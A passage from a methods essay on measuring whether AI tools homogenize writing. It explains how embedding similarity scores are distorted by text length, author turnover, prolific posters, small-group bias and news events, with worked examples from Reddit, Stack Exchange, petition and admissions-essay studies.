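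The other 19% amounts to 0.0017, less than half the standard error implied by the original estimate's p-value of 0.021, so it isn't evidence of a smaller real effect.

Wide bins can allow replacements that are noticeably longer or shorter than the originals, but very narrow bins may leave a long text with few possible replacements, or none except itself. The placebo also preserves anything that usually goes with length. If very short comments are mostly jokes and thanks, a placebo month with many short comments will contain many jokes and thanks.

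### A simulation with fixed content

To deal with that last problem, Liu and Shu built artificial months from a single pool of 8,000 comments, each at least 200 words long. They embedded every comment at 13 lengths, from its first three words to its first 200. For each group and month, they drew 1,000 comments from the pool and cut them to match the real distribution of lengths. Every artificial month therefore had the same mix of topics and authors on average.

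The simulated asymmetry was 0.0069 under DeBERTa, or 78% of the real asymmetry. Under BGE it was 0.0144, or 96% of the real 0.0151, and under mpnet it was 0.0032, nearly equal to the real 0.0031. Using a model less sensitive to length therefore reduced the false result, but length could still account for all of the asymmetry that remained under mpnet.

Cutting a comment to its first ten words removes content as well as length, so "fixed content" is slightly inaccurate. The opening of a long comment may also differ from a complete short comment. But neither problem is likely to explain the result, because the placebo uses complete comments and gave nearly the same answer.

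Liu and Shu also simulated two groups whose comments differed only in length. One group's comments shrank by 30% over two years and then stayed at that length, while the other group's never changed length. Although nothing happened in December 2022, the analysis found a significant break at that date in 55% of runs with DeBERTa, 70% with BGE and 10% with mpnet. With DeBERTa, each additional ten percentage points of shrinkage increased the size of the false break by about 0.002.

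Even with no change in length, 10% to 15% of runs were significant at the 5% level. The regression method underestimates the uncertainty in slowly changing monthly series, so a p-value of 0.02 from this design is weak evidence even if the score is sound.

### Longer answers on Stack Exchange

Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer websites where ChatGPT can often replace a human answer. Liu and Shu analyzed 575,000 answers posted from January 2018 to March 2024 on four technical sites and four sites about subjects such as history and travel. On the two largest technical sites, the raw DeBERTa scores jumped after ChatGPT's release.

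| Site | Average words before and after | Jump in real data | Jump in length placebo | Jump after removing the placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super User | 103 and 109 | 1.62 | 1.90 | −0.32 |
| Unix & Linux | 95 and 110 | 1.63 | 2.09 | −0.05 |

The jumps are in standard deviations of each site's monthly scores in 2021–22. A researcher could easily have reported the third column as homogenization caused by AI, but the placebo produced jumps at least as large. On Reddit, the false break appeared because text length stopped declining, whereas here answers got longer.

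The direction of the error also depends on the model. On these answers, the DeBERTa score rose with length, the mpnet score fell until answers reached about 40 words, and the BGE score hardly changed. But BGE was very sensitive to length on Reddit, so a model that is insensitive to length on one collection still needs to be tested on others.

### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to add average length to the regression. When Liu and Shu did this for Reddit and let the effect of length differ between the groups, the asymmetry fell from 0.0089 to 0.0024 (p = 0.073). But the homogeneity score depends on the whole distribution of lengths, not just the average. Under the averaging formula, the average cosine is 0.98 for a month in which every comment has 60 words, but 0.95 for a month in which half the comments have 10 words and half have 110, even though the average length is the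 same.

A second remedy is to stratify the texts by length. Liu and Shu sorted comments into five bands, with cut points at 15, 28, 47 and 86 words, calculated the homogeneity score within each band, and averaged the five scores with equal weight. A month with more short comments then gets the same score as the month before if similarity within each band stays the same. The method needs enough texts in every band, and it ignores pairs from different bands.

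Grouping texts into length bands doesn't completely remove the effect of length, because lengths can still drift within a band, especially the top one, which has no upper limit. Liu's corrected scores for conservatives still had a correlation of 0.60 with average length, though this fell to 0.05 after removing a straight-line trend from both the scores and average length. For left-leaning users in the same forum, the correlation was 0.42 even after the same adjustment. Controlling for length within the bands barely changed the results for either group.

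The third remedy, residualizing on the placebo, is to regress the real monthly scores on the placebo scores and analyze the residuals. This accounts for the whole distribution of lengths. But two series that both drift over time will be correlated even if they are unrelated, so the regression may remove some real convergence along with the effect of length. Subtracting the placebo scores from the real scores avoids having to estimate the relationship between them from the data.

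The next table gives the asymmetry under each remedy, in standard deviations, with the series starting in 2019. The second row shows the regression result converted to the same units.

| Treatment of length | DeBERTa | BGE | mpnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.96 (p = 0.021) | 2.63 | 0.67 |
| Average length in the regression | 1.07 (p = 0.073) | – | – |
| Length strata | 1.09 (p = 0.26) | 0.44 | 0.08 |
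| Residual after the placebo | 0.59 (p = 0.48) | −0.50 | −0.58 |

All three remedies remove most of the DeBERTa result. Stratifying by length is probably the best default for a large collection, since it is easy to explain and doesn't assume a linear relationship with length. The placebo is useful as a check on the stratified scores. When Liu replaced each comment with one of the same length from the same group, the correlation between the placebo and the corrected DeBERTa scores was 0.36, compared with 0.97 for the raw scores.

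Centering the embeddings does not replace any of these. After centering, similarity under DeBERTa was high for very short and very long comments and low for those of medium length.

Experiments with two groups can often use a simpler method, such as comparing only texts of similar length. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that AI-written reviews of conference papers are longer than human ones and much more alike. The AI reviews were still more alike when the comparison included only the range of lengths the two groups shared. Length is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, although the groups' average lengths can still differ within that range.

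The effect Doshi and Hauser found in short stories is less clear-cut. Writers with access to AI ideas wrote stories that were 10% to 17% longer. When Liu and Shu controlled for length, these stories were still more similar under DeBERTa, by 0.21 standard deviations (p = 0.06), but the effect was smaller than without the control.

### What remains of the Reddit finding

Liu's reanalysis used length strata and mpnet embeddings of all 6.06 million comments. It estimated the break for conservatives at 0.13 standard deviations (95% interval −0.21 to 0.48), compared with 0.96 under the original measure. This is good evidence against a break of the size first reported, though a smaller one is possible.

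The evidence about the difference between left and right is much weaker. The corrected estimate is 0.04 standard deviations, but the true difference would have to be about 3.5 for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The original measure gave a difference of 2.38. So the reanalysis removes support for the claim that conservatives were affected more, but it doesn't show that the two groups were affected equally.

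Length also explained a second result that had seemed to support the first. The original study found that comments had become more uniform in their word entropy, a measure of how varied a comment's words are, and that this change was much larger on the right. But among right-leaning users, the spread of word entropy correlated at 0.98 with the spread of comment lengths. Among comments in the same length band, the change was the same on both sides.

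One change remained when measured within length bands. The squared distance between the average embeddings of left- and right-leaning users fell from 0.0145 in 2019 to 0.0018 in 2022 in r/AskConservatives, and from 0.0080 to 0.0025 in r/AskALiberal. A length placebo never gave a distance above 0.001, so differences in length can't explain the decline. The two sides had stopped converging by the time ChatGPT appeared, and Liu doesn't claim to know why they converged. Newcomers and the news cycle also affected similarity in these forums.

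### A census of 31 studies

Liu and Shu reviewed homogenization studies. The table shows how many they judged to be at medium or higher risk of this error, by embedding model and type of comparison.

| Embedding model | Groups compared at one time | Periods compared |
|---|---|---|
| Masked-word or general language model | 3 of 4 | 1 of 1 |
| Commercial embedding model | 0 of 5 | 2 of 4 |
| Sentence-pair or similar model | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |
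| Other or unclear | 1 of 1 | 0 of 2 |

Ten of the 31 studies are at risk, including the original Reddit study. Half of the 12 studies that compare periods are at risk, compared with about a fifth of the others. Liu and Shu couldn't verify that any of those 12 had adjusted its similarity scores for length.

These ratings are Liu and Shu's own judgments. Four of them rest on incomplete information, and the search didn't cover the whole literature. A high rating means the conditions for the error are present, not that the study's result is wrong.

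*The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026), a study of 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews, is on the list of exposed studies, but its main finding comes from star ratings, which text length can't distort in this way. It found that unverified reviews became more negative in the week after OpenAI released new models or cut prices.

### When length is part of the effect

Correcting for length can also remove a real change, because AI tools often make people's texts longer and some of the added material may be the same for everyone. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) studied a writing tool on the petition website Change.org. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access eleven weeks before users in Australia, who served as the comparison group. Access raised the median length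 of petitions by 54 words, or 49%. It also raised the average cosine similarity between petitions by 0.056, from a baseline of 0.240, as measured with an OpenAI embedding model.

Length alone probably doesn't explain that increase in similarity. If the OpenAI model were as sensitive to length as BGE was in the Reddit truncation test, and similarity rose steadily with the logarithm of length, a 49% increase in length would add only about 0.02 to similarity. This estimate is rough because the OpenAI model's sensitivity to petition length is unknown. A length placebo on the petitions would show whether length explains the increase.

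The tool seems to have caused much of the extra length. Among people who wrote their first petition without access and their second with it, the second was 39% longer. For people whose access didn't change, the difference was 6% to 7%. The 0.056 is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much the tool raised the similarity score overall. Comparing petitions of equal length would answer a narrower question and could introduce a new bias, because someone who writes 160 words unaided may care more about the cause than someone who gets 160 words from the tool.

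People may also write more because they have more to say. Suppose there are five popular proposals for cutting a town's traffic, and each resident names one at random. If we represent each answer by the proposals it contains, the average cosine between two answers is 0.2. If each resident names three, the average rises to 0.6. The answers overlap more, even though the residents' opinions haven't changed. Whether to correct for length depends on whether the researcher wants to measure the ideas people express or the ideas they hold.

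A badly designed placebo can also hide real convergence. Suppose an assistant adds the same closing paragraph to everyone's answers, so that nearly all the long texts contain it. The placebo would replace those texts with other long ones that contain the same paragraph. This would reproduce the rise in similarity, and the researcher might attribute the rise to length. Drawing the replacements only from texts written before the assistant existed prevents this mistake, as long as there are enough long ones. The problem is probably minor in the Stack Exchange results, because about four-fifths of the months in those data came before ChatGPT.

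## Accounting for who writes and what they respond to

A homogeneity score describes the texts from one period, and different people may write in the next. The score can rise because some people left and others joined, because a few people wrote most of the texts, or because everyone was reacting to the same news.

### The composition effect

Suppose drivers write a share p of a town's answers about traffic and bus riders write the rest. If you pick two answers at random from a large collection, both come from drivers with probability p², both come from bus riders with probability (1 − p)², and one comes from each group with probability 2p(1 − p). Let a be the average similarity between two drivers' answers, b the average between two bus riders' answers, and c the average between a driver's answer and a bus rider's. The homogeneity score is then

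H = p²a + (1 − p)²b + 2p(1 − p)c

If a and b are both 0.40 and c is 0.20, an even split gives a score of 0.30. If some bus riders move away and drivers then write 80% of the answers, the score rises to 0.336 because of a composition effect, although nobody has changed their mind.

The same formula can be rearranged as

H = pa + (1 − p)b − p(1 − p)D, where D = a + b − 2c

For large groups, D is the squared distance between the two groups' average embeddings. Changes in membership therefore affect the score if one group's texts are more alike than the other's or if D is large, but not otherwise.

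On Reddit, the balance between left and right has little effect. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, the largest yearly value of D between left- and right-leaning users of r/AskConservatives is 0.0145. If the two sides were equally varied, going from an even split to 80–20 would raise the forum's score by 0.09 × 0.0145, or 0.0013, which is about 1% of the average similarity between random comments under the same embedding model, mpnet.

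The overall score can also fall while each group converges.

| | Drivers' share | Similarity within each group | Similarity between groups | Homogeneity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.300 |
| Drivers write most answers | 80% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.336 |
| Each group converges, but the groups move apart | 50% | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.275 |

The last row shows what polarization might look like. Drivers agree more with other drivers and bus riders with other bus riders, but the town as a whole is more diverse than before. A researcher who knows which group each writer belongs to should report a, b and c as well as the overall score.

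### New people or changed minds

Surveys that question the same people repeatedly can show how often adults change their minds, without any of the problems of embeddings. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used the General Social Survey, which interviewed groups of American adults three times over four years. They wanted to know whether people's changes of opinion last or whether people drift back to a settled view. They fitted this equation to each person's three answers, y₁, y₂ and y₃:

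y₃ = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁

If changes last, the second answer predicts the third much better than the first answer does, and φ is close to 1. If changes are temporary, the first two answers predict the third equally well, and φ is 0.5.

For most of the 183 items, φ was between 0.5 and 0.6, and 40% of the items showed no evidence of lasting change. One item asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape, and 257 of 2,259 people changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all those changes had been temporary or mistaken, about half of the 257 would have repeated the new answer at the third interview. But 147 did, about 18 more than half, and those 18 are less than 1% of the sample.

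Public opinion can still change a great deal when few individuals change their minds, because younger people replace older ones. American opinion on both gay marriage and marijuana shifted considerably in those years. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that many individuals changed their views on gay marriage, but that the shift on marijuana came mainly from generational replacement.

Their method can't detect convergence, however. If everyone moves toward the average but keeps their relative position, β changes and φ doesn't, as they acknowledge. Researchers also disagree about how stable adults are. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, notes that studies with longer panels find changes after major life transitions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* argues that researchers disagree because they have asked whether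 people change instead of how much.

Writing also changes partly because new authors replace older ones. Underwood, Kiley and colleagues (2022), in *Cohort Succession Explains Most Change in Literary Culture*, analyzed 10,830 works of fiction from 1880 to 1999. The author's year of birth better explained 54.7% of the variation that time could explain, and the book's year of publication better explained the rest. Authors changed over their careers, but much more slowly as they aged.

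The effects of age, current events and generation are hard to separate completely. As Vaisey (2023) explains in *Cohorts and Cultural Change*, researchers want to estimate these three effects from only two variables. A writer's age is the publication year minus the birth year, so the data alone can't fully distinguish growing older from belonging to an earlier generation.

Another approach is to divide the change in an average into parts. Beheim and Baldini, in *Evolutionary Decomposition and the Mechanisms of Cultural Change*, describe a way to do this exactly, based on an equation from evolutionary biology. A simple version is

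change = (S₂ − S₁) + e(N − S₂) − l(L − S₁)

where S₁ and S₂ are the averages for people who stayed, before and after, N is the average for newcomers, L is the average for people who left, e is the newcomers' share of the second period's texts, and l is the leavers' share of the first period's.

Suppose support for better buses rises from 50% to 52% among residents who stay. Support is 30% among those who leave, who write 40% of the first year's answers, and 80% among those who arrive, who write 40% of the second year's. Overall support rises by 21 percentage points, from 42% to 63%. Of that rise, 2 points come from people changing their minds, 11 from arrivals and 8 from departures.

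*Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?* applies this kind of decomposition to the topics of more than 23,000 English-language works of fiction. Turnover among authors had a stronger effect than change in individual authors' writing, and the arrival of new authors mattered almost twice as much as the departure of old ones. Simulations suggested that arrivals mattered more because authors' careers differ in length.

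These studies of fiction explain why the average book changed, but they don't show whether books became more alike, because new authors could make literature either more or less varied. They show that turnover among authors is a serious alternative to the explanation that individual writers changed, especially over decades. Turnover can matter over shorter periods in an online forum, where membership can change as much in three years as the population of novelists does in thirty.

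### What each remedy estimates

Researchers have several ways to deal with changes in who writes, and they answer different questions.

| Remedy | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Follow the same people | Change among those who stayed |
| Author fixed effects | Average change within a person, for a score that each text has |
| Reweight to a fixed population | The score if the measured mix of groups had stayed the same |
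| Give each author equal weight | How much people differ, instead of how much texts differ |
| Use equal sample sizes | The same quantity as before, with less distortion from comparing large groups with small ones |

Finding out whether AI changes people's ideas requires following the same individuals over time or, better, running an experiment. But a study of whether a forum offers its readers fewer ideas than it used to should keep the composition effect. If everyone with an unusual view has left, readers see a narrower range of ideas, whatever the cause.

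### Following the same people

Burtch ran a check of this kind on veteran Kaggle contestants. Such checks are especially important for Reddit, where membership changes quickly. Liu and Shu found that newcomers, defined as authors whose first comment in a group came after December 2022, wrote 73% of the later comments by both left- and right-leaning users in r/AskConservatives, and 42% of those by left-leaning users in r/AskALiberal.

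The original Reddit study reported that the rise in similarity disappeared among people who had been active throughout, and concluded that newcomers had caused it. But for this check it calculated the embeddings with a different method and used only the first 128 tokens of each comment instead of the first 256, so the two results weren't on the same scale. With the corrected measure, Liu and Shu found no significant shift among the right-leaning users who stayed. This revealed little about newcomers, because text length had produced the original rise, which left no shift for newcomers to explain.

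Newcomers' comments were slightly more alike than those of established users in the same month, by 0.005 to 0.014. This was true on both the left and the right, so Liu and Shu argue that newcomers can't have caused a difference between the sides. But newcomers wrote a much larger share of the comments on the right, so they could have caused a small one. If newcomers and established users had the same average embedding, this gap would raise the right's score by 0.002 to 0.004 more than the left's. This matters little on Reddit, where the corrected scores show no clear difference between the sides, but it could be important elsewhere.

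Liu and Shu also examined what 4,198 newcomers had written on Reddit before they joined. After allowing for each group's trend, they found no shift specific to those who joined after ChatGPT's release (p = 0.35). This check can show whether a forum began to attract a different kind of person.

People who stay in a forum may differ from those who leave. Suppose a forum has 50 supporters and 50 opponents of a fee on cars, and 40 opponents leave because they are tired of being outvoted. The 60 people who remain have not changed their views, so an analysis of only these people would show no convergence, even though opponents have gone from half the forum to a sixth.

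The bias can also go in the opposite direction. If the people who stay are the ones who adapt to a forum's consensus, following them will exaggerate how much the forum changes its average member. Long-standing members may also be older, and Underwood and colleagues found that older authors changed less. A researcher can get some idea of the problem by comparing the first-year texts of those who later left with those of the people who stayed.

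In r/AskConservatives, the squared distance between left and right fell from 0.0045 in 2019 to 0.0008 in 2022 among all users, and from 0.0045 to 0.0016 among those already active in 2019. So turnover probably doesn't explain all of the convergence. But the margins of error are wide, and Liu and Shu say the data can't show how much of the convergence came from each source.

### Fixed effects

A regression with author fixed effects gives each author a separate baseline and estimates how far their later texts depart from it. It can include authors who appear in only some periods, as long as each contributes at least two texts. However, it requires a score for each text, and similarity is measured between pairs of texts.

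The usual solution is to score each text by its average similarity to everyone else's. This score can change even if the author keeps writing the same thing. In the town with similarities of 0.40 within groups and 0.20 between them, every resident starts with a score of 0.30. When drivers' share of the answers rises to 80%, each driver's score rises to 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.20, or 0.36, and each bus rider's falls to 0.24. If most of the people who stay are drivers, the regression will make the average person appear to have become more conventional.

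Comparing the same pairs of people over time is safer. If Ana and Ben both write in each of two years, the researcher calculates the similarity of their texts in each year and takes the difference, then averages the differences over all such pairs. Newcomers can't affect the result. The researcher should estimate the margin of error by recalculating the result with one person left out at a time, as in Jo and Raghavan's experiments.

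The outcome also has to measure differences between people, unlike the regressions on individual users in the WildChat study.

### Reweighting to a fixed population

Reweighting keeps everyone in the analysis but counts some texts more than others, so that the groups have the same shares in every period. If drivers write 80% of this year's answers and wrote 50% of last year's, each driver's answer gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 and each bus rider's a weight of 0.5/0.2. The weighted homogeneity score is

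H = Σ wᵢwⱼ(xᵢ · xⱼ) / Σ wᵢwⱼ

where both sums run over all pairs of different texts. In the example, this brings the score back from 0.336 to 0.30.

The result depends on which year's population the researcher chooses. Suppose the drivers' share rises from 50% to 80%, similarity within each group rises from 0.40 to 0.45, and similarity between groups stays at 0.20.

| Population held fixed at | Score before | Score after | Change |
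|---|---|---|---|
| Actual shares in each year | 0.300 | 0.370 | 0.070 |
| 50% drivers | 0.300 | 0.325 | 0.025 |
| 80% drivers | 0.336 | 0.370 | 0.034 |

Between 0.025 and 0.034 of the increase comes from people writing more alike, and the rest is a composition effect. It's best to report results for both fixed populations, since neither is the correct one.

Reweighting corrects only for characteristics the researcher has measured. If the bus riders who stay are the least enthusiastic ones, weighting them up won't restore the views of those who left. Reweighting can't help if a group has disappeared, and it becomes unreliable when a group is nearly gone. Suppose only 20 of 1,000 answers come from bus riders and the researcher weights them up to half the total. The sample then carries about as much information as 78 equally weighted answers, and one bus rider with unusual views can change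 the result.

### Prolific authors and busy threads

A person's own texts usually resemble one another more than they resemble other people's. Suppose one resident posts 50 comments on a forum and 50 others post one each. About a quarter of all pairs consist of two comments by the prolific resident. If those pairs have an average similarity of 0.40 and all other pairs 0.10, the homogeneity score is 0.17. When that resident stops posting, the score drops to 0.10, and the forum seems to have become much more diverse.

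A few prolific authors and busy threads seem to have dominated early r/AskConservatives. Even after the correction for length, the similarity score for right-leaning users fell by 0.0056 between 2019–20 and 2021–22. Liu and Shu separated pairs that shared an author or a thread (a post and its replies) from unrelated pairs. Unrelated pairs became only slightly less alike, which accounts for 0.0016 of the fall. The other 0.0040 occurred because those authors and threads came to dominate the forum less.

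Pairs of comments from the same thread were about twice as similar as pairs of unrelated comments, but they made up less than 0.6% of all pairs. To have this much effect, they must have been far more common in the early months, when the forum was presumably smaller.

Prolific authors may also have exaggerated the distance between left and right. For r/AskConservatives in 2019, the distance of 0.0145 is based on monthly data and includes pairs by the same author. When Liu and Shu pooled the whole year and excluded those pairs, the distance was only 0.0045. Pooling may explain some of the drop, but a few frequent posters can easily make two groups look further apart than they are.

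The simplest remedy is to exclude every pair of texts by the same author and give each author the same total weight. A researcher can also draw one random text per author and repeat the draw many times. To account for threads, a researcher can similarly keep only pairs from different threads.

Averaging each author's embeddings into one also gives authors equal weight, but only if the researcher doesn't rescale the averages to length 1 afterward. Averaging cancels out some of the differences between an author's texts, which makes the average shorter. Suppose texts by the same author have a similarity of 0.30 and texts by different authors 0.10. With ten texts per author, the squared length of each average is 0.37, so rescaling raises the similarity between two authors from 0.10 to 0.10/0.37, or 0.27. The rescaled similarity rises further if people post more often, even if the similarities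 between their texts stay the same.

Excluding pairs in the same thread can also discard evidence. People in a thread are all responding to the same post, so similarity within threads is arguably a better measure of shared ideas than similarity across the forum. After December 2022, comments in the same thread became less alike in r/AskConservatives than in r/AskALiberal, by 0.030 relative to the earlier trend. Liu and Shu call this suggestive evidence of the opposite of homogenization, though their test produces significant results too often. Threads had also grown, from an average of 28.5 comments to 42.9.

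### Small groups look further apart

Researchers often measure whether two groups have converged by comparing their average embeddings. Green, Hobbs and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Distances in High Dimensional Spaces*, show that the result is too large on average, because sampling error moves the two averages apart even if the groups are identical. The expected squared distance is

true squared distance + sampling variance of the difference between the averages

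For independent texts with embeddings of length 1, the sampling variance of a group's average embedding is (1 − H)/n, where H is the homogeneity score and n is the number of texts. Suppose two groups' texts come from the same distribution, with H = 0.40. If each group has 50 texts, the expected squared distance between their averages is 0.024. If one has 10 texts and the other has 90, it is 0.067. The expected squared distance between a minority and a majority can therefore be nearly three times that between two equal-sized groups, even when there are no real differences.

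Green and colleagues demonstrated this with tweets containing the word "children". They assigned users to groups at random, so the true distance between the groups was zero. Larger samples reduced the measured distances, but the ratio between the distances in the 90–10 and 50–50 comparisons hardly changed as the sample grew from 200 tweets to 10,000. Collecting more data therefore doesn't help a researcher who judges a distance by comparing it with others.

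Their remedy is to estimate the sampling variance and subtract it. For embeddings of length 1 and independent texts, this gives exactly D = a + b − 2c, with a and b averaged only over pairs of different texts. Liu and Shu used this formula. The correction mattered because, with 1,000 comments on each side, even identical groups would have an uncorrected squared distance of about 0.0018 under mpnet, the same value they report for left and right in r/AskConservatives in 2022.

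The corrected distance can be slightly negative, which Green and colleagues interpret as no difference. They recommend squared distance because corrected versions of ordinary distance and cosine similarity remain somewhat biased. If people contribute several texts each, the variance estimate also has to account for this.

Word counts have the same problem. *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy, 2019) examines how differently Republicans and Democrats spoke in the US Congress from 1873 to 2016, using data with 508,352 distinct two-word phrases. If one Republican and one Democrat each say a single phrase, the phrases will almost certainly differ, so by a naive measure one phrase will seem enough to identify a speaker's party. Because there are so many possible phrases, large collections have the same problem to a lesser degree.

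One of their solutions is a leave-out estimator. To judge how Republican a phrase is when a particular person says it, they count only how often other people in each party use it. A phrase that one senator likes then no longer counts as evidence about that senator's party. They also repeat the analysis with parties assigned to speakers at random. A sound measure should show no difference between these random parties.

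Without correction, the parties' language appeared no more distinct in recent years than in the past. With the preferred correction, the chance of guessing a speaker's party from a one-minute speech was 54% in 1873–75, 57% in 1989–90 and 73% in 2007–09. Gentzkow and colleagues also controlled for speakers' state, region, gender and other factors, because the parties draw their members from different places and regional differences in speech could otherwise be mistaken for party differences.

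Researchers studying convergence can borrow the random-party test. They shuffle people between the groups, keeping each person's texts together, and recalculate the distance. The average distance over many shuffles should be close to zero. Equal sample sizes make comparisons between distances fairer, but each distance is still too large unless researchers also correct it. The samples should contain equal numbers of people, since 500 texts by ten people are far less informative than 500 texts by 500 people.

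### When everyone writes about the same news

The same people can write more similar texts simply because something important has happened. Liu and Shu chose 30 American political events in advance, from the first Trump impeachment inquiry to the assassination of Charlie Kirk, and measured the weekly similarity between comments in different threads. They removed the slow trend and expressed each change in robust standard units, which are based on medians so that a few extreme weeks don't distort them.

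Similarity rose by 1.3 to 2.1 units among left- and right-leaning users of both forums in the week of an event and the week after. None of 500 sets of randomly chosen ordinary weeks produced an effect that large. The effect was gone by the sixth week.

Liu and Shu measured how much of the comments' squared length lay along the leading direction of each week's centered embeddings, to separate a shared subject from a shared way of discussing it. This "agenda" measure rose by 1.70 units in r/AskALiberal and 1.25 in r/AskConservatives around the events. Similarity in the remaining directions and similarity within threads hardly changed.

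They acknowledge that the separation isn't clean. The leading direction is the one along which the week's comments have the most in common or differ the most, so by definition it is partly related to overall similarity. It could also capture positions. If a scandal turned everyone against a politician, their shared opinion might lie along the same direction as the shared subject.

The timing of events can make AI seem to have an effect when it doesn't. The largest jump in similarity in r/AskALiberal, 13.3 units, came in the week of October 7, 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel, and the next largest came in the summer and autumn of 2024. These weeks all fall after ChatGPT's release, so a simple before-and-after comparison of the forum could make the resulting similarity look like an effect of AI.

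A comparison group helps if it reacts to the same news. Left- and right-leaning users of the same forum are good comparisons for each other in this respect, because their monthly scores were strongly correlated (0.74 to 0.79). Scores from different forums were less correlated (0.22 to 0.46), so r/AskALiberal is a weaker comparison for r/AskConservatives. Comparing only texts that answer the same question removes more of the effect of the news, though people may still choose the same example from it.

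### Applicants, prompts and AI use change together

College admissions essays combine several of these difficulties. *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* covers 81,663 applications to a selective American engineering school from the 2020 to 2024 admissions cycles. It uses fee waivers, which depend on financial need, to identify lower-income applicants. In 2020, their essays used shorter words and were easier to read than other applicants' essays. By 2024, these differences had largely disappeared.

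The averages of the two groups converged, but this doesn't show that individual applicants became more alike. Two groups can have the same average word length while the essays within each become more varied. Averages can also converge because the mix of applicants changes. The pandemic disrupted schooling during this period, and many colleges stopped requiring test scores, which changed the applicant pool in ways that differed by income.

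The study's analysis of admission decisions shows how easily such changes can look like an effect of ChatGPT. Over the whole period, the gap in admission odds between fee-waived and other applicants was significantly wider after ChatGPT (p = 0.025). But it hardly changed between the 2023 cycle, which the researchers count as the last before ChatGPT, and the 2024 cycle, the first after it (p = 0.95). The gap widened between 2022 and 2023, and the researchers suggest that the end of pandemic-era testing policies caused this. A measure of essay diversity could show a false effect of ChatGPT for the same reason, including in before-and-after comparisons like the one by Moon and colleagues.

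AI use also differed by income. A detector that compared each essay's wording with human and GPT-4o essays put 22.7% of applicants with fee waivers in its highest category of use, against 18.7% of the others. Nearly equal shares of the two groups, 40.5% and 39.5%, had no detectable use. The detector isn't precise, since it attributed 3% to 5% of the average essay to AI even in essays written before ChatGPT existed.

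Comparing heavy AI users with non-users therefore also means comparing slightly different mixes of incomes. Based on the published figures, fee-waived applicants made up about 35% of heavy users and 31% of those with no detectable use. If the two income groups were equally varied and the squared distance between their average embeddings was as large as 0.1, this difference in income mix would change the homogeneity score by only about 0.001. Differences that the fee waiver doesn't capture could affect the score more. For example, rejected applicants used AI more than admitted ones, and their essays might have been more conventional even without AI.

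Applicants could also choose among eight essay prompts, including one that allowed any topic. Based on the number of essays on each prompt, two randomly chosen applicants answered the same one about 20% of the time. Suppose essays on the same prompt are 0.10 more similar than essays on different prompts. If more applicants chose the popular prompts and the proportion of pairs sharing a prompt rose to 30%, the homogeneity score would rise by 0.01. The published counts combine all five cycles, so it isn't clear whether applicants' choices changed.

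A fairer test would compare essays on the same prompt in neighboring cycles, separately for fee-waived and other applicants, and combine the results with fixed weights. This would exclude any convergence that came from applicants choosing the same prompts. If AI tools steer people toward particular prompts, that is part of their effect, so researchers should report changes in prompt choice separately.

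## Checking the measure against human judgments

Researchers can use the texts and dates they already have to test how length, membership and the news affect a diversity score. But to test whether the score reflects differences in ideas at all, they need people to read texts and judge which ones express the same idea.

The check must show that the score changes when only the ideas change, and stays nearly the same when only the style changes. A correlation between the score and people's ratings of ordinary texts shows neither, because ideas and style usually vary together. Suppose a score measures only style, and diversity of style correlates at 0.7 with diversity of ideas across groups of essays. The score will then correlate at 0.7 with the ratings of people who judge the ideas perfectly, which would seem a good result compared with most published validations. It's safer to use texts in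 which someone has deliberately controlled the ideas, the style or both.

### The content test

Tevet and Berant built such a test in 2020. They knew how diverse each set of texts should be because they had told the writers how varied to make it.

Crowd workers received one of three kinds of prompt: the first four sentences of a story, a comment from Reddit, or the first three words of a sentence. Each worker wrote five responses that differed as much as possible in content and structure. The worker then chose one and rephrased it five times, keeping the meaning but changing the words. This produced 100 varied sets and 100 rephrased sets for each kind of prompt. A measure of content diversity should score the varied sets higher.

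The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and the instructions the writers followed. BERTScore compares the embeddings of individual words, and BERT-STS is a model trained on human similarity ratings. Sentence-BERT gives each sentence its own embedding, and Tevet and Berant compared these embeddings by cosine similarity.

| Measure | Story endings | Replies to comments | Sentence completions |
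|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Cosine of n-gram counts | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| BERTScore | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| BERT-STS | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Human ratings | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

With 100 sets in each of two classes, even a score that puts every varied set above every rephrased one has a rank correlation of 0.87 rather than 1, unless many sets have tied scores. The human ratings of story endings were therefore close to perfect. With the best cutoff, they sorted 95% of those sets correctly, compared with 90% for Sentence-BERT and 77% for distinct n-grams. People found the replies much harder, sorting 81% correctly, barely ahead of Sentence-BERT's 79%.

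Word counts did better than chance, although the workers had tried to vary their wording in both kinds of set. Tevet and Berant point out that it's fairly easy to say one thing in many ways but almost impossible to say many things without changing the words. A measure can therefore do well on the test partly by detecting varied wording.

To remove this advantage, they collected 6,000 sets and kept half, sorting them by distinct n-grams, cutting the list into groups of 40, and taking equal numbers of varied and rephrased sets from each group. Distinct n-grams then no longer predicted which kind a set was. Sentence-BERT's correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.63 for story endings, from 0.68 to 0.53 for replies, and from 0.80 to 0.73 for completions, so some of its earlier success seems to have come from differences in wording. On samples of 200 of these harder sets, the human ratings had correlations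 of 0.70 to 0.84, and Sentence-BERT's were about 0.1 lower on each task.

The content test is a good reason to prefer sentence embeddings to word counts. It's weaker evidence that a score can detect convergence in a population, because it compares five different ideas with one idea repeated five times, and essays from consecutive years never differ that much. The test also leaves out the case that matters most in studies of AI assistance, where people's ideas don't change but their styles converge. A score that dropped sharply whenever writers adopted a common style could still pass the test.

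### How to ask for ratings

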